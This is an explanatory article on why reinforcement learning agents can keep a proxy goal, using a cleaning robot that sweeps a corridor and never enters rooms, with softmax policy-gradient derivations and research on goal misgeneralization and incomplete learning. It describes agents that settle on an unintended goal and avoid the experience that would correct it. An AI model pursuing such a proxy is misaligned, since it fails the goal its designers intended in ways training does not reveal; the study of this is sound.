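# How reinforcement learning agents can keep a proxy goal by avoiding the experience that would correct it

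## Learning from a fixed dataset and learning from one's own behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions, not from a list of right answers. It tries something, receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most other machine learning starts from a collection of examples that somebody assembled beforehand. A reinforcement learning program generates its own examples, because its actions affect what it sees next. If it has learned something close to what its designers wanted but not quite the same, its behaviour can keep it out of the situations where the difference would show up in its score.

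### Agent, reward and policy

The learner is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes their interaction as a loop. At each step, the agent is in a state, which is the current situation as the agent observes it, and takes an action. The environment then returns a single number, the reward, and a new state. A run of steps with a natural end, such as one game, is an episode. The sum of its rewards is its return, though many algorithms count later rewards a little less. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, to make the average return as high as possible. The policy is now usually a neural network.

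The running example is a cleaning robot in a building with one long corridor and several rooms behind closed doors that it can open. An episode is one shift. The robot scores 0.6 for sweeping the corridor and 1.0 for carefully cleaning the rooms. Some rooms have carpets, and if the robot runs its brush over one, the shift scores −1. These scores match the designers' preferences exactly. They most want clean rooms, and they would rather have no cleaning at all than a ruined carpet.

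Early in training the robot drives around mostly at random and soon comes across the corridor. Sweeping it only requires going straight with the brush down, and the robot gets the 0.6 every time. After a few hundred shifts it has learned "sweep the corridor", and it does little else and never opens a door.

### Two objectives

Supervised learning is the standard way to train on prepared examples. Each example pairs an input x with the right answer y. The model turns x into an answer of its own, f_θ(x), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A loss function ℓ measures how far that answer is from y, and training searches for the θ with the smallest average loss:

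$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

The symbol E stands for an average, and D for the distribution the examples come from, which does not depend on θ. Suppose the designers had trained the robot this way, on recordings of a human cleaner who spends half of all shifts in the rooms. Half of the examples would then show rooms throughout training, however the robot's behaviour changed. If the model got carpets wrong, carpets would keep appearing in the examples and adding to the loss. A supervised model also learns nothing about carpets if its dataset has none, but its own mistakes cannot make the dataset cover less.

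The reinforcement learning objective looks similar on the page:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta},\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

Here π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, and r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. The new ingredient is d, the state visitation distribution: how often a given policy finds itself in each state. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) has the definition for a single step of an episode, namely the probability that an agent following the policy is in state s at that step. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, averages over all T steps:

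$$d^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s\}\Big]$$

The bracketed sum counts the steps that the agent spends in s. So θ affects J in two ways, through the agent's choice of action and through the states in which it acts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) compare the two kinds of learning in these terms in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*. In supervised learning, the distribution of samples is fixed and the loss changes with the model, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function is fixed and the distribution of episodes changes with the policy.

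To see where the dependence comes from, it helps to write out the probability of one whole episode τ, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does (leaving aside any randomness in the reward):

$$p_\theta(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

An episode's probability is a product of factors. The environment determines the factors for the starting state and the transitions between states, and the policy contributes one factor per step. If any factor is zero, the episode never happens, and its reward adds nothing to the average. Several small factors can also make an episode very rare. If cleaning a room carefully takes four decisions in a row, and an untrained robot makes each of them with probability 0.1, it will clean carefully in one shift out of ten thousand on average.

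For the robot the whole objective boils down to two numbers. Let p be the probability that it spends a shift in the rooms, and q the probability that, once in there, it works carefully and does not brush a carpet. Its average score per shift is

$$J(p,q)=0.6\,(1-p)+p\,(2q-1)$$

since a shift in the rooms brings 1 with probability q and −1 otherwise. Two things follow. Going into the rooms beats the corridor only if 2q − 1 is more than 0.6, which means q above 0.8; a robot that is careful three times out of four still does better to stay outside. And when p is zero, q drops out of the formula. The robot scores 0.6 whether it would treat carpets perfectly or ruin every one of them, so its reward contains no information about which. One network handles both corridor and rooms, so practice in the corridor may well shift q, but nothing pushes it in the right direction.

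### Who collects the data

Designers can train a policy on data it did not generate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates the target policy, which learning improves, from the behaviour policy, which acts and generates the experience. In on-policy learning the two are the same, so the agent learns only from data produced by the policy being updated. Off-policy learning also uses data from other policies, such as earlier versions of the same agent, a human demonstrator or a hand-written controller. This adds complexity and often makes training less stable.

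On-policy algorithms discard their data after every update and collect more with the new policy. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that they can therefore use a rare example only once. If the robot went through a door by accident in its first hour, the data from that shift would inform one update and then be discarded. An off-policy learner would keep the data in a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and could learn from it again later. This helps only if the buffer contains useful experience. If the robot has filled the buffer itself over months in the corridor, it will contain little besides experience of the corridor.

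*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of how much data an agent needs, uses "coverage" to mean how well the data support the policy one wants to end up with. An agent that learns while acting creates its own coverage, while a learner with a fixed dataset inherits it. Steier therefore does not treat coverage as a bottleneck for the acting agent. This is true of the algorithms in the survey, which explore on purpose by taking actions for what they may teach rather than because they look best now. It is not true of every agent that learns while acting, because an algorithm that mostly strengthens whatever has been rewarded so far will cover the corridor well but may collect little data elsewhere.

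The same property gives learning from one's own behaviour a real advantage. Nie, who writes about language models (where the state is the prompt plus the text so far), calls reinforcement learning a local improvement procedure because its updates apply to the states the current model visits. If the robot keeps bumping into the same corner of the corridor, the data will contain many of those collisions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes the same strength in on-policy learning, but adds that this kind of learning does not reliably bring in useful behaviour that the learner almost never shows, because there is little of it to reinforce.

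### Proxy goals and the situations that expose them

The intended goal is what the designers wanted the reward to make the agent pursue, which in the example is a clean building with its carpets intact. A proxy goal, such as "sweep the corridor", is a different goal that earns similar reward in the situations the agent has met. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes a goal to an agent if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, so the word "goal" need not imply anything about what goes on inside the network.

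Learners often find a proxy first. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective, either because they depend on simpler features or because their rewards come more often. Both reasons apply to the corridor.

A situation is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal earn different reward in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally for whole levels, where a level is one complete layout of the environment, such as one maze. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the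 intended goal. The robot's building is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.4, since sweeping the corridor earns 0.6 and the best policy earns 1.0.

Yet the robot can work in that building for years without a single shift that shows it. The formal definition compares the proxy policy with the best possible policy, while a learning algorithm compares only the things the agent has tried. Abdel Sadek and colleagues remark that training in distinguishing levels discourages policies that pursue the proxy at the expense of the true goal. This is true for an optimiser that searches over all policies, but for an agent that learns from its own shifts, it depends on what the agent does in the level. It is therefore useful to speak of distinguishing situations inside a level and to ask whether the agent ever enters them.

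### Missed gain and unseen loss

The closed doors keep the robot from learning two things. It never gets the 1.0 for careful cleaning, so it never learns that the proxy earns less reward. This is a missed gain, a better behaviour that the agent never tries. It also never learns that going straight ahead with its brush down, as it does in the corridor, would take it over the carpet in a room and score −1. This is an unseen loss, a penalty for the proxy in a situation that the agent never enters.

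The missed gain and the unseen loss can occur separately. Without the carpets, only the missed gain would remain. If the carpets stayed but the reward for the rooms were lowered to 0.6, only the unseen loss would remain. The robot would then get the highest reward possible in that building, but its behaviour on carpets would still be left to chance. The reward curve would not reveal this, whereas a designer who knew that 1.0 was possible could detect a missed gain from it.

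On-policy learning can miss large gains. In one set of experiments in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021), on a task with a chain of states, on-policy updates settled on an easy "low-hanging fruit" policy and stayed with it. This happened even on a chain of only fifteen states, where that policy got a tenth of the best policy's reward.

The harm also differs. A missed gain reduces the designers' reward by 0.4 on every shift from the beginning, and never by more. An unseen loss does no harm until somebody props the doors open or moves the robot to a building without a corridor. It then becomes a case of goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations after training on a correct reward. The reward function always included the −1, but a penalty has no effect on a policy until some episode incurs it.

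### Four ways a proxy can meet its test

Whether training corrects a proxy depends on how the agent's path and the distinguishing situations lie to each other, and there are four possibilities.

Training may contain no situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. For example, the robot's training building may have no rooms, or the rooms may be locked. No exploration method would then reveal the difference, and only changing the building would help. The best-known demonstration is of this kind. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward.

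At the other extreme, pursuing the proxy quickly leads the agent to the experience that could correct it. Had the robot learned "sweep every floor you can reach", it would have gone through the doors on the first day, swept the carpets by the afternoon, and received many rewards of −1. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to earn reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly the fewer are left. As it got better at chopping, it cleared the forest, went through a long stretch of almost no reward, and then learned to leave trees standing. Such experience does not guarantee a correction. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

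The rest of the discussion is about the unreached and rarely reached cases, which lie between these. In both, the doors are unlocked and the rooms are part of the training environment, but the robot's policy keeps it away from them. The boundary between the two cases depends on how long training lasts. The usual policy networks never give an action a probability of exactly zero, but a robot that enters a room once in a million shifts on average, and trains for a hundred thousand, will most likely never enter one during training.

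Suppose the robot goes into a room once in a thousand shifts, or a hundred times in a hundred thousand. Whether that is enough to learn from depends partly on who controls the rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study rarity that the designer sets. They prove that if a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and training stops within ε of the best average return (on a scale from 0 to 1), then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can pass as good enough whenever α is no larger than ε. In their mazes, standard training needed distinguishing levels to make up between 1% and 10% of the total, depending on the game, to learn the intended goal. The designer's share stays fixed throughout training, whereas the robot's rate is part of its policy, so every update can change it. When the robot does go in and sweeps as usual, it scores −1 instead of the 0.6 it would have earned in the corridor.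 It can avoid a repeat by learning to clean around carpets well enough to get q above 0.8, which takes practice in rooms, or by opening fewer doors.

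## Why rarely tried behaviour is corrected slowly

A robot that enters a room once in a thousand shifts collects some evidence about rooms. But even if it knew the exact average reward of every possible action at every update, so that luck played no part, it would still take a very long time to start cleaning rooms. The delay comes from the way policies usually turn numbers into probabilities.

### How an option's score changes

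To keep the algebra short, let the robot make a single choice per shift from a list of options, such as "sweep the corridor" or "clean the rooms carefully". Researchers call a problem of this kind a bandit. The policy holds a score θ(a) for each option a. A softmax policy turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

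The average reward is J = Σ π(b) r(b), summed over all options b. Policy gradient methods, the most common way of training a policy directly, move each score in proportion to the effect that a small change in it would have on J. Raising θ(a) makes option a more likely and every other option less likely, since the probabilities have to add up to one. Differentiating the softmax gives the sizes of these changes:

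$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial \theta(a)}=\pi(a)\,(1-\pi(a)),\qquad \frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial \theta(a)}=-\pi(a)\,\pi(b)\ \text{ for } b\neq a$$

Multiplying each change by the reward of its option and adding up leaves

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a)}=\pi(a)\,r(a)-\pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)=\pi(a)\,\big[r(a)-J\big]$$

The bracket is the advantage A(a), which is how much better option a does than the policy's average. So during training

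$$\frac{d\theta(a)}{dt}=\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

Here each update advances time t by its step size η, which is small. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) build their analysis on this equation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*.

An option's score therefore changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. An option with an advantage of 0.4 that the robot takes once in a thousand shifts gains score about as slowly as one with an advantage of 0.0004 that it takes on nearly every shift. This would happen even if the robot did not have to try an option to learn from it, because the probability also appears in the exact gradient, to which every option contributes at every update.

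### The robot's two options

Take the corridor at 0.6 and careful room cleaning at 1.0, with nothing else on the list. Write p for the probability of the rooms and Δ for the gap of 0.4. The average reward is 0.6 + Δp. The advantage of the rooms is then Δ(1−p), and that of the corridor is −Δp. Putting these into the score equation, the score of the rooms rises at Δp(1−p) and that of the corridor falls at the same rate, so the difference between the two grows at 2Δp(1−p). With two options p depends only on this difference, and it changes p(1−p) times as fast as the difference does. Hence

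$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The probability now appears squared. It enters once through the score equation and once more because a softmax hardly responds to score changes when an option is already very unlikely. Integrating from a starting value p₀ up to one half gives the time until the robot chooses the rooms as often as the corridor:

$$t=\frac{1}{2\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

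For small p₀ the first term dominates, so an option ten times as rare takes about ten times as long. A robot that starts with a 0.1 probability of choosing the rooms needs about 17 time units. From 0.01 it needs 135, and from 0.001 it needs 1,266, which is nearly 3,200 updates at a step size of 0.4. The climb from 0.001 to 0.01 takes 1,131 of the 1,266 units, while the average reward rises only from 0.6004 to 0.604. A designer would see an almost flat reward curve for nearly nine tenths of that time and could easily conclude that training had finished.

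Supervised learning has no such stretch. If a teacher labelled "rooms" as correct every time, and training reduced the usual loss, −log p, the equation would be dp/dt = 2p(1−p)². Starting from 0.001, p would reach one half in about 4 time units, compared with 1.5 when starting from 0.1. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) make the same comparison for a small bandit in *Ray Interference*. They attribute the extra factor in the reinforcement learning equation to the learner's own policy producing the data.

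With the exact gradient, the agent does eventually learn to choose the better option. The right-hand side of the equation for p is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the probability of the better option keeps rising. Mei and colleagues proved a general version for any number of options. After t updates, the shortfall from the best reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point in training. This bound is loose for the robot, whose probability of choosing the better option starts at 0.001. The bound falls below the robot's initial shortfall of 0.4 only after 2.5 million updates, while the two-option formula predicts that the probability reaches one half after about 3,200.

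### How a mediocre option draws probability

With two options, p can only go up, but with three, a robot's p can fall to 0.001. Mei and colleagues gave a bandit rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and started the policy with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 respectively. The average reward is 0.149, so the best option has an advantage of 0.851 and the second best has 0.751. But the second best is five times as likely, so at first its score rises at about 0.038, compared with 0.009 for the best option. The policy moved to the 0.9 option and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. When they swapped the first two starting probabilities, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates.

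Options worse than the mediocre one can make the best option even rarer. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) calls this self-trapping. Suppose the robot sweeps the corridor in 97% of shifts, cleans the rooms carefully in 1% and ruins a carpet in 2%. Its average reward is 0.572, so the corridor, at 0.6, has a positive advantage of 0.028. Multiplied by 0.97, this raises the corridor's score at 0.027. The score of careful cleaning rises at only 0.004, so its probability falls after normalising. All these rewards are correct, but the −1 that teaches the robot not to ruin carpets is also the only reason the corridor's reward is above average.

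Mei and colleagues worked out when this happens with three options. Close to the mediocre option, the best option's score gains on it only if the best option is sufficiently more likely than the worst. With r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the rewards from best to worst, the condition is

$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(3)}\ \ge\ \frac{r_2-r_3}{2\,(r_1-r_2)}$$

For the robot, the right-hand side is 1.6/0.8 = 2. If the robot cleans carefully less than twice as often as it ruins a carpet, the corridor's lead keeps growing, at least for a while.

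### Wrong rewards, right rewards and improbable options

The starkest results on this attraction come from a paper on a different problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the reward used in training differs from the true one, as it often does for language models. The policy is a softmax over a finite set of outputs for one input. Each output has a feature vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the parameters. If the feature vectors are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other), the scores follow the equation above. Otherwise, an update to one output's score also changes the scores of outputs that resemble it.

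They prove that wrong rewards on improbable outputs hardly matter: two policies stay close if their reward functions differ only on a set of outputs with a low enough starting probability. The probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time, by a factor of about 22,000 per time unit for feature vectors of length one, so the guarantee covers long training only for outputs that are almost impossible. In the robot's case, the insensitivity lasts far longer than the theorem guarantees. If the designers had mistakenly set the reward for careful room cleaning to −1, a robot starting at a probability of 0.001 would differ from a correctly trained one by less than a percentage point for the first 1,100 time units.

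If a wrong reward on a rarely tried option makes almost no difference to an agent's behaviour, neither does the right one. This matters for proxy goals because the designers can value clean rooms correctly and still get a robot that behaves the same way.

Shang and colleagues' main theorem compares two training runs with orthonormal features. There is one best output, one mediocre output and a group of bad ones, and the best output starts out much less likely than the mediocre one. The first run uses the true reward, and the second changes it only by scoring the mediocre output as low as the bad ones. The theorem shows that the first run can take arbitrarily longer than the second if the best output starts out improbable enough. In the first run, the best output loses probability until the mediocre one has nearly all of it, and there the gradient almost vanishes. Scoring the mediocre output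 too low keeps training from passing through this stage, which is why the paper's title describes some errors as beneficial.

"Any amount" refers to the difference between the two times as the starting probability π₀ of the best output goes to zero. No single agent stalls for ever under these conditions. The time provably grows at least as fast as π₀ to the power −14/13 with the true reward, and at most as fast as 1/π₀ with the altered one. Ignoring constants, the ratio between these bounds is only about three when the best output starts with a probability of one in a million.

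In the controlled experiments, the true reward was 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all the others. Trained with exact gradients, the policy first shifted its probability to the mediocre output and stalled there. When the mediocre output earned −1 instead, the policy went straight to the best one. The difference in training time between the two setups grew as the researchers lowered the starting probability of the best output, and runs with sampled gradients followed the same trend.

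The runs on the true reward are the relevant ones for an agent that learns a wrong goal from a correct reward. Although the reward in those runs was correct, the policy settled on 0.8 when 1 was available, just as the robot settles on the corridor. The recommendation applies less well to the robot. Designers could give it no reward for the corridor, but the reward would then no longer match what they want, and a robot that could not yet handle carpets would get little reward.

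The theory covers only one input, a linear softmax and exact gradients, and these limits matter more here than in its original setting. A goal is a pattern of behaviour across many situations, which a model with one input cannot represent. An unseen loss occurs in a situation that the agent does not enter, which has no counterpart in a bandit. Similarity between options can also change the outcome. Shang and colleagues prove that when the features of the best and the mediocre output point in opposing directions, the delay grows and the policy may never reach the best output. When the features are similar, practice on the mediocre output can help with the best one. A robot might benefit in this way if sweeping corridors taught it something useful about rooms, but a bandit calculation cannot show whether it did. The paper also reports experiments on neural networks, and in one set a language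 model that earned half the reward for each of two instructions sometimes learned only the easier one.

### Several decisions in a row

Once the agent moves through states, the score equation gains a factor. Mei and colleagues write the gradient for the score of action a in state s as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d^{\pi}(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

Here d is the state visitation distribution defined earlier, with later steps counting slightly less, and γ is the discount factor, a number just under 1 that shrinks each later reward. The factor d(s) accounts for the unseen loss. A robot standing on a carpet with its brush down may be almost certain to start sweeping, but it is almost never on a carpet, so the correction is slow because d(s) is small.

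The two factors interact. Go back to the version of the robot that first opens a door with probability p and then works carefully with probability q, and give each decision its own pair of scores. For small p, the exact gradient yields

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx 2p^2\,(2q-1.6),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=4p\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

The robot becomes more careful as long as it sometimes enters the rooms, but only at a rate proportional to p. Meanwhile, p falls until carefulness, q, reaches 0.8, the level at which entering the rooms becomes worthwhile. Dividing one equation by the other shows how far p falls by then. It falls by a little over half if the robot starts out careful half the time, and to a fiftieth of its starting value if the robot starts out careful one time in five. Under the formula, the robot does reach 0.8, but p must then recover from that much lower value at the slow rate worked out for two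 options.

*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem in which this happens repeatedly. Its main states form a chain, and no state has more than three actions. In each of these states the agent can stop and collect about 0.5, or carry on towards a reward of nearly 1. Carrying on earns more only if the agent already acts well in the states further along. At first it doesn't, so training lowers the probability of carrying on. By the time the agent has learned to act well further along, it rarely carries on from the current state. Li and colleagues proved that learning the right action in a state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places earlier in the learning order. If one state took 1,000 updates, the state two places later would take at least about 32,000, and the state two places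 after that 5.6 million, ignoring constant factors.

Over the whole chain this compounds into a lower bound of

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates just to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. |S| is the number of states, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead over which rewards still count. The agent has exact gradients, starts with equal probabilities for its actions and begins equally often in every state. Bad luck, a lopsided start and unvisited states therefore cannot explain the delay. It is a worst case that the researchers designed to be slow, and ordinary tasks need not look like it. But its basic ingredient, an action that is a bad idea until the agent has learned something else, is common enough, and opening a door before one can handle carpets is an example.

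### Attempts to speed up the escape

A common remedy is entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the policy random. Mei and colleagues proved that with this bonus the shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, compared with a rate of 1/t for plain policy gradient. The bonus also slightly changes which policy is best. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the robot's best policy would be to clean the rooms in 98% of shifts and sweep the corridor in the rest. If the robot's probability p of cleaning the rooms has already fallen to 0.001, the bonus raises the effective gap from 0.4 to about 1.1. This gap is still multiplied by p, so the early climb is less than three times as fast. The bonus is mainly useful for keeping the probability from falling that low. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a stronger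 penalty, the log barrier, which pushes the policy away from near-zero probabilities. With the right weight, the worst-case number of updates is no longer exponential and grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

Other methods, such as natural policy gradient, remove the action's probability from the score equation. Natural policy gradient rescales each step by how strongly it changes the policy's behaviour. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for a softmax policy, this also cancels the state distribution out of the update. The method's convergence does not slow down as the number of states grows, which Li and colleagues contrast with their own lower bound. They see this as a reason why related algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used training method) do well in practice.

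*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gets a similar effect from a one-line change that skips the gradient through the softmax, so that each score moves at the rate of its advantage. With this change, the robot's three times to reach a probability of one half would be about 5, 11 and 17 units instead of 17, 135 and 1,266. The paper's motivating example is a guessing game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. Softmax policy gradient learned to avoid tails and recovered slowly after the switch. When the game also had a third option that always loses, softmax policy gradient's losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while a method without the probability factor kept them constant.

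Another approach is to weaken the factor without dropping it. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020), Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that from some starting points the escape takes at least C/(Δ·π₀) updates, where C is a constant and π₀ is the starting probability of the best option. This matches the leading term of the two-option formula. Larger steps and normalised gradients did not work well in their tests. They replaced the exponential in the softmax with a power of the score's absolute value. With a power of two, the factor becomes the square root of the probability, so an option with probability 0.001 is treated as if its probability were about 0.03.

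Mei and Osband's newer method keeps the softmax and weights each term of the gradient by the option's advantage times how surprising the option is. In the limiting case it ignores every option with a negative advantage, so ruining a carpet no longer makes the robot more likely to choose the corridor. From the bad start with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, it escaped in far fewer updates than the 7,000 that plain policy gradient took. They bound the escape time by the logarithm of the ratio between the favoured option's probability and the best option's, but the bound also divides by the total probability outside the favoured option. If the robot can choose only between the corridor and careful cleaning, there is no harmful third option whose effect the method can remove, and working through the limiting case gives slightly slower learning than plain policy gradient. They also found a counterexample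 in which the method stalls when states share parameters, although it still recovered faster than policy gradient in an image-classification bandit with a shared network.

Training on data collected by another policy does not automatically remove the factor either. Schaul and colleagues found that the plateaus in their bandit disappeared when a uniformly random policy chose the options, but *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that softmax policies can stall for a number of updates proportional to the number of options even when the objective comes from off-policy data. Both can be true because random data removes the plateau only if the learner leaves out the standard correction for such data, which Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. The correction multiplies each example by the learner's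 own probability for the option, divided by the probability under the policy that collected the data. If a human spends half of all shifts in the rooms and a robot chooses them with probability 0.001, a recording of the human there would get a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, in the robot's training.

All of these speed-ups rescale the advantage, which the theory mostly assumes is known. A robot that learns from its own shifts has to estimate it. If the robot visits a room once in a thousand shifts, dividing by the probability of that visit makes it count a thousand times as much, even if the robot ruined a carpet there.

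## Which mistakes self-collected experience corrects and which it keeps

An exact gradient uses the true average reward of every option. A robot that learns from its own shifts has only estimates of those averages, some of which will be wrong. If the robot rates an option too highly, it will choose that option, earn less than it expected and lower the estimate. If it rates an option too poorly, it will stop choosing that option and get no new evidence to correct the estimate.

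### A learner that tries everything once

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 2 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 1. A learner tries each once and from then on always picks the one with the higher average so far. Half of all learners get 0 from B on that single try. They never go back to B, because A's average stays at 0.5 and B's stays at 0.

The other half get a 2 and carry on with B, but a run of zeros can still put them off. B's average drops below 0.5 when fewer than a quarter of its payments have been 2s, for instance after one 2 and four 0s. To find out how often that happens, keep a running total that starts at zero, rises by 3 with every 2 and falls by 1 with every 0. The total is negative exactly when B's average is below 0.5. Let ρ be the probability that the total ever falls one step below its present level. If the next payment is 0, it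 does so at once. If the next payment is 2, it rises by 3 and then has four steps to fall:

$$\rho=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\rho^{4}$$

The total tends to rise, so the relevant solution is the one below 1, about 0.54. Roughly 54% of learners therefore settle on A permanently, assuming a learner stays with B when the averages are equal. Trying each option ten times at the start lowers the share to about 8%, but no fixed number of tries brings it to zero.

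If B instead gives a reward of 2 only one time in ten, its average reward is 0.2. One learner in ten gets a 2 on the first try and overrates B. That learner keeps choosing B, mostly gets 0, and its estimate of B falls below 0.5 after about seven more tries. So every learner ends up correctly choosing A.

The robot can overestimate some options while underestimating others. It rates the rooms too low, perhaps because it ruined a carpet on an early visit, and it would drive across a carpet because it rates that as highly as sweeping the corridor. A few shifts in the rooms would teach it about carpets, but its low estimate of the rooms leads it to avoid them. An underestimate of one option can therefore preserve overestimates of actions the agent can try only after choosing that option.

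### Learning that stops early

Economists call this problem incomplete learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) treated a shop's choice of price as a bandit problem in which the seller does not know how demand depends on price and can find out only by trying prices. Unlike the learner above, this seller follows the best possible plan, which takes into account what it would learn from each price. Yet it may never find out the true demand, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. It values future income less than present income, so at some point another experiment costs more than the information is worth. Later economists extended the result from a short list of prices to a continuous range.

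Harrison and colleagues studied a simpler seller, of a kind common in practice, who always charges the price that looks best for the next customer. In one of their examples, the seller knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, but not which. If the seller comes to assign probability two thirds to the second line, the price with the highest expected revenue is exactly 1. Both lines give a one-half probability of a sale at that price, so no customer's decision can change the seller's belief, and the price stays at 1. The best price is 0.78 if the first line is true and 1.33 if the second is.

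This seller stays at 1 because 1 looks best, and 1 happens to be the only price that provides no evidence. The seller has had no bad luck and is not sure of anything false. Sweeping the corridor similarly gives the robot no evidence about the rooms, since it earns 0.6 whatever they are like. The seller's loss is small, at 6 to 8% of revenue, and easy to avoid. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who keeps away from uninformative prices learns the truth exponentially fast, and they give two variants of the short-sighted rule whose total loss stays below a constant however many customers arrive. Both results require the seller to know in advance what the two possibilities are, and therefore which price to avoid.

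### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the same asymmetry in people and organisations and calls it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. Learners who adapt more slowly, less precisely or with a poorer memory are less biased, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

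The usual policy networks give every action some probability, so even a robot that expects little reward from the rooms would enter them now and then. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains despite such occasional visits. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The average over all draws has an expected value of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. Because the later draws dilute a high start more than a low one, a starting average of 1 shrinks to 1/6 on average, while a starting average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. The bias disappears as samples accumulate, but that takes a long time for a robot that opens a door once in a thousand shifts.

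Better statistical reasoning helps only partly. A Bayesian learner gives a small sample the right weight, and Denrell proves that such learners' estimates are unbiased on average. But if they collect more data after a good impression, and payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of them still end up with estimates below their prior mean. A minority end up far enough above it to balance the average.

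The trap can also occur without random payoffs. In an experiment by Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, every choice had a fixed outcome, and people went wrong by generalising. The 101 participants played beekeepers who met 16 varieties of cartoon bee, which differed in legs, body pattern, wings and antennae, each with two possible values. Bees with one particular combination of two of these features, a quarter of all varieties, were dangerous. In each of 64 trials, a participant saw a bee and either harvested its honey or avoided the hive. Harvesting earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and lost 10 cents if they were dangerous, and avoiding the hive earned nothing. One group learned whether the bee was dangerous only if they harvested, and the other group learned it on every trial.

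Suppose the dangerous bees are the striped ones with double wings. Someone who notices only the stripes finds that half of the striped bees sting. Harvesting from striped bees then loses 4 cents on average, so it makes sense to avoid them all. This proxy rule, "avoid stripes", is right about three quarters of the varieties, but someone who follows it stops harvesting from striped bees with single wings and so never learns that they are friendly.

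In a final test without feedback, the group that had always seen the outcome chose correctly in 81.5% of trials, compared with 71.5% for the group that had seen it only after harvesting. The harvest-only group's choices also matched a one-feature rule in more trials (83% against 74%). Average earnings did not differ significantly, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested from nearly everything.

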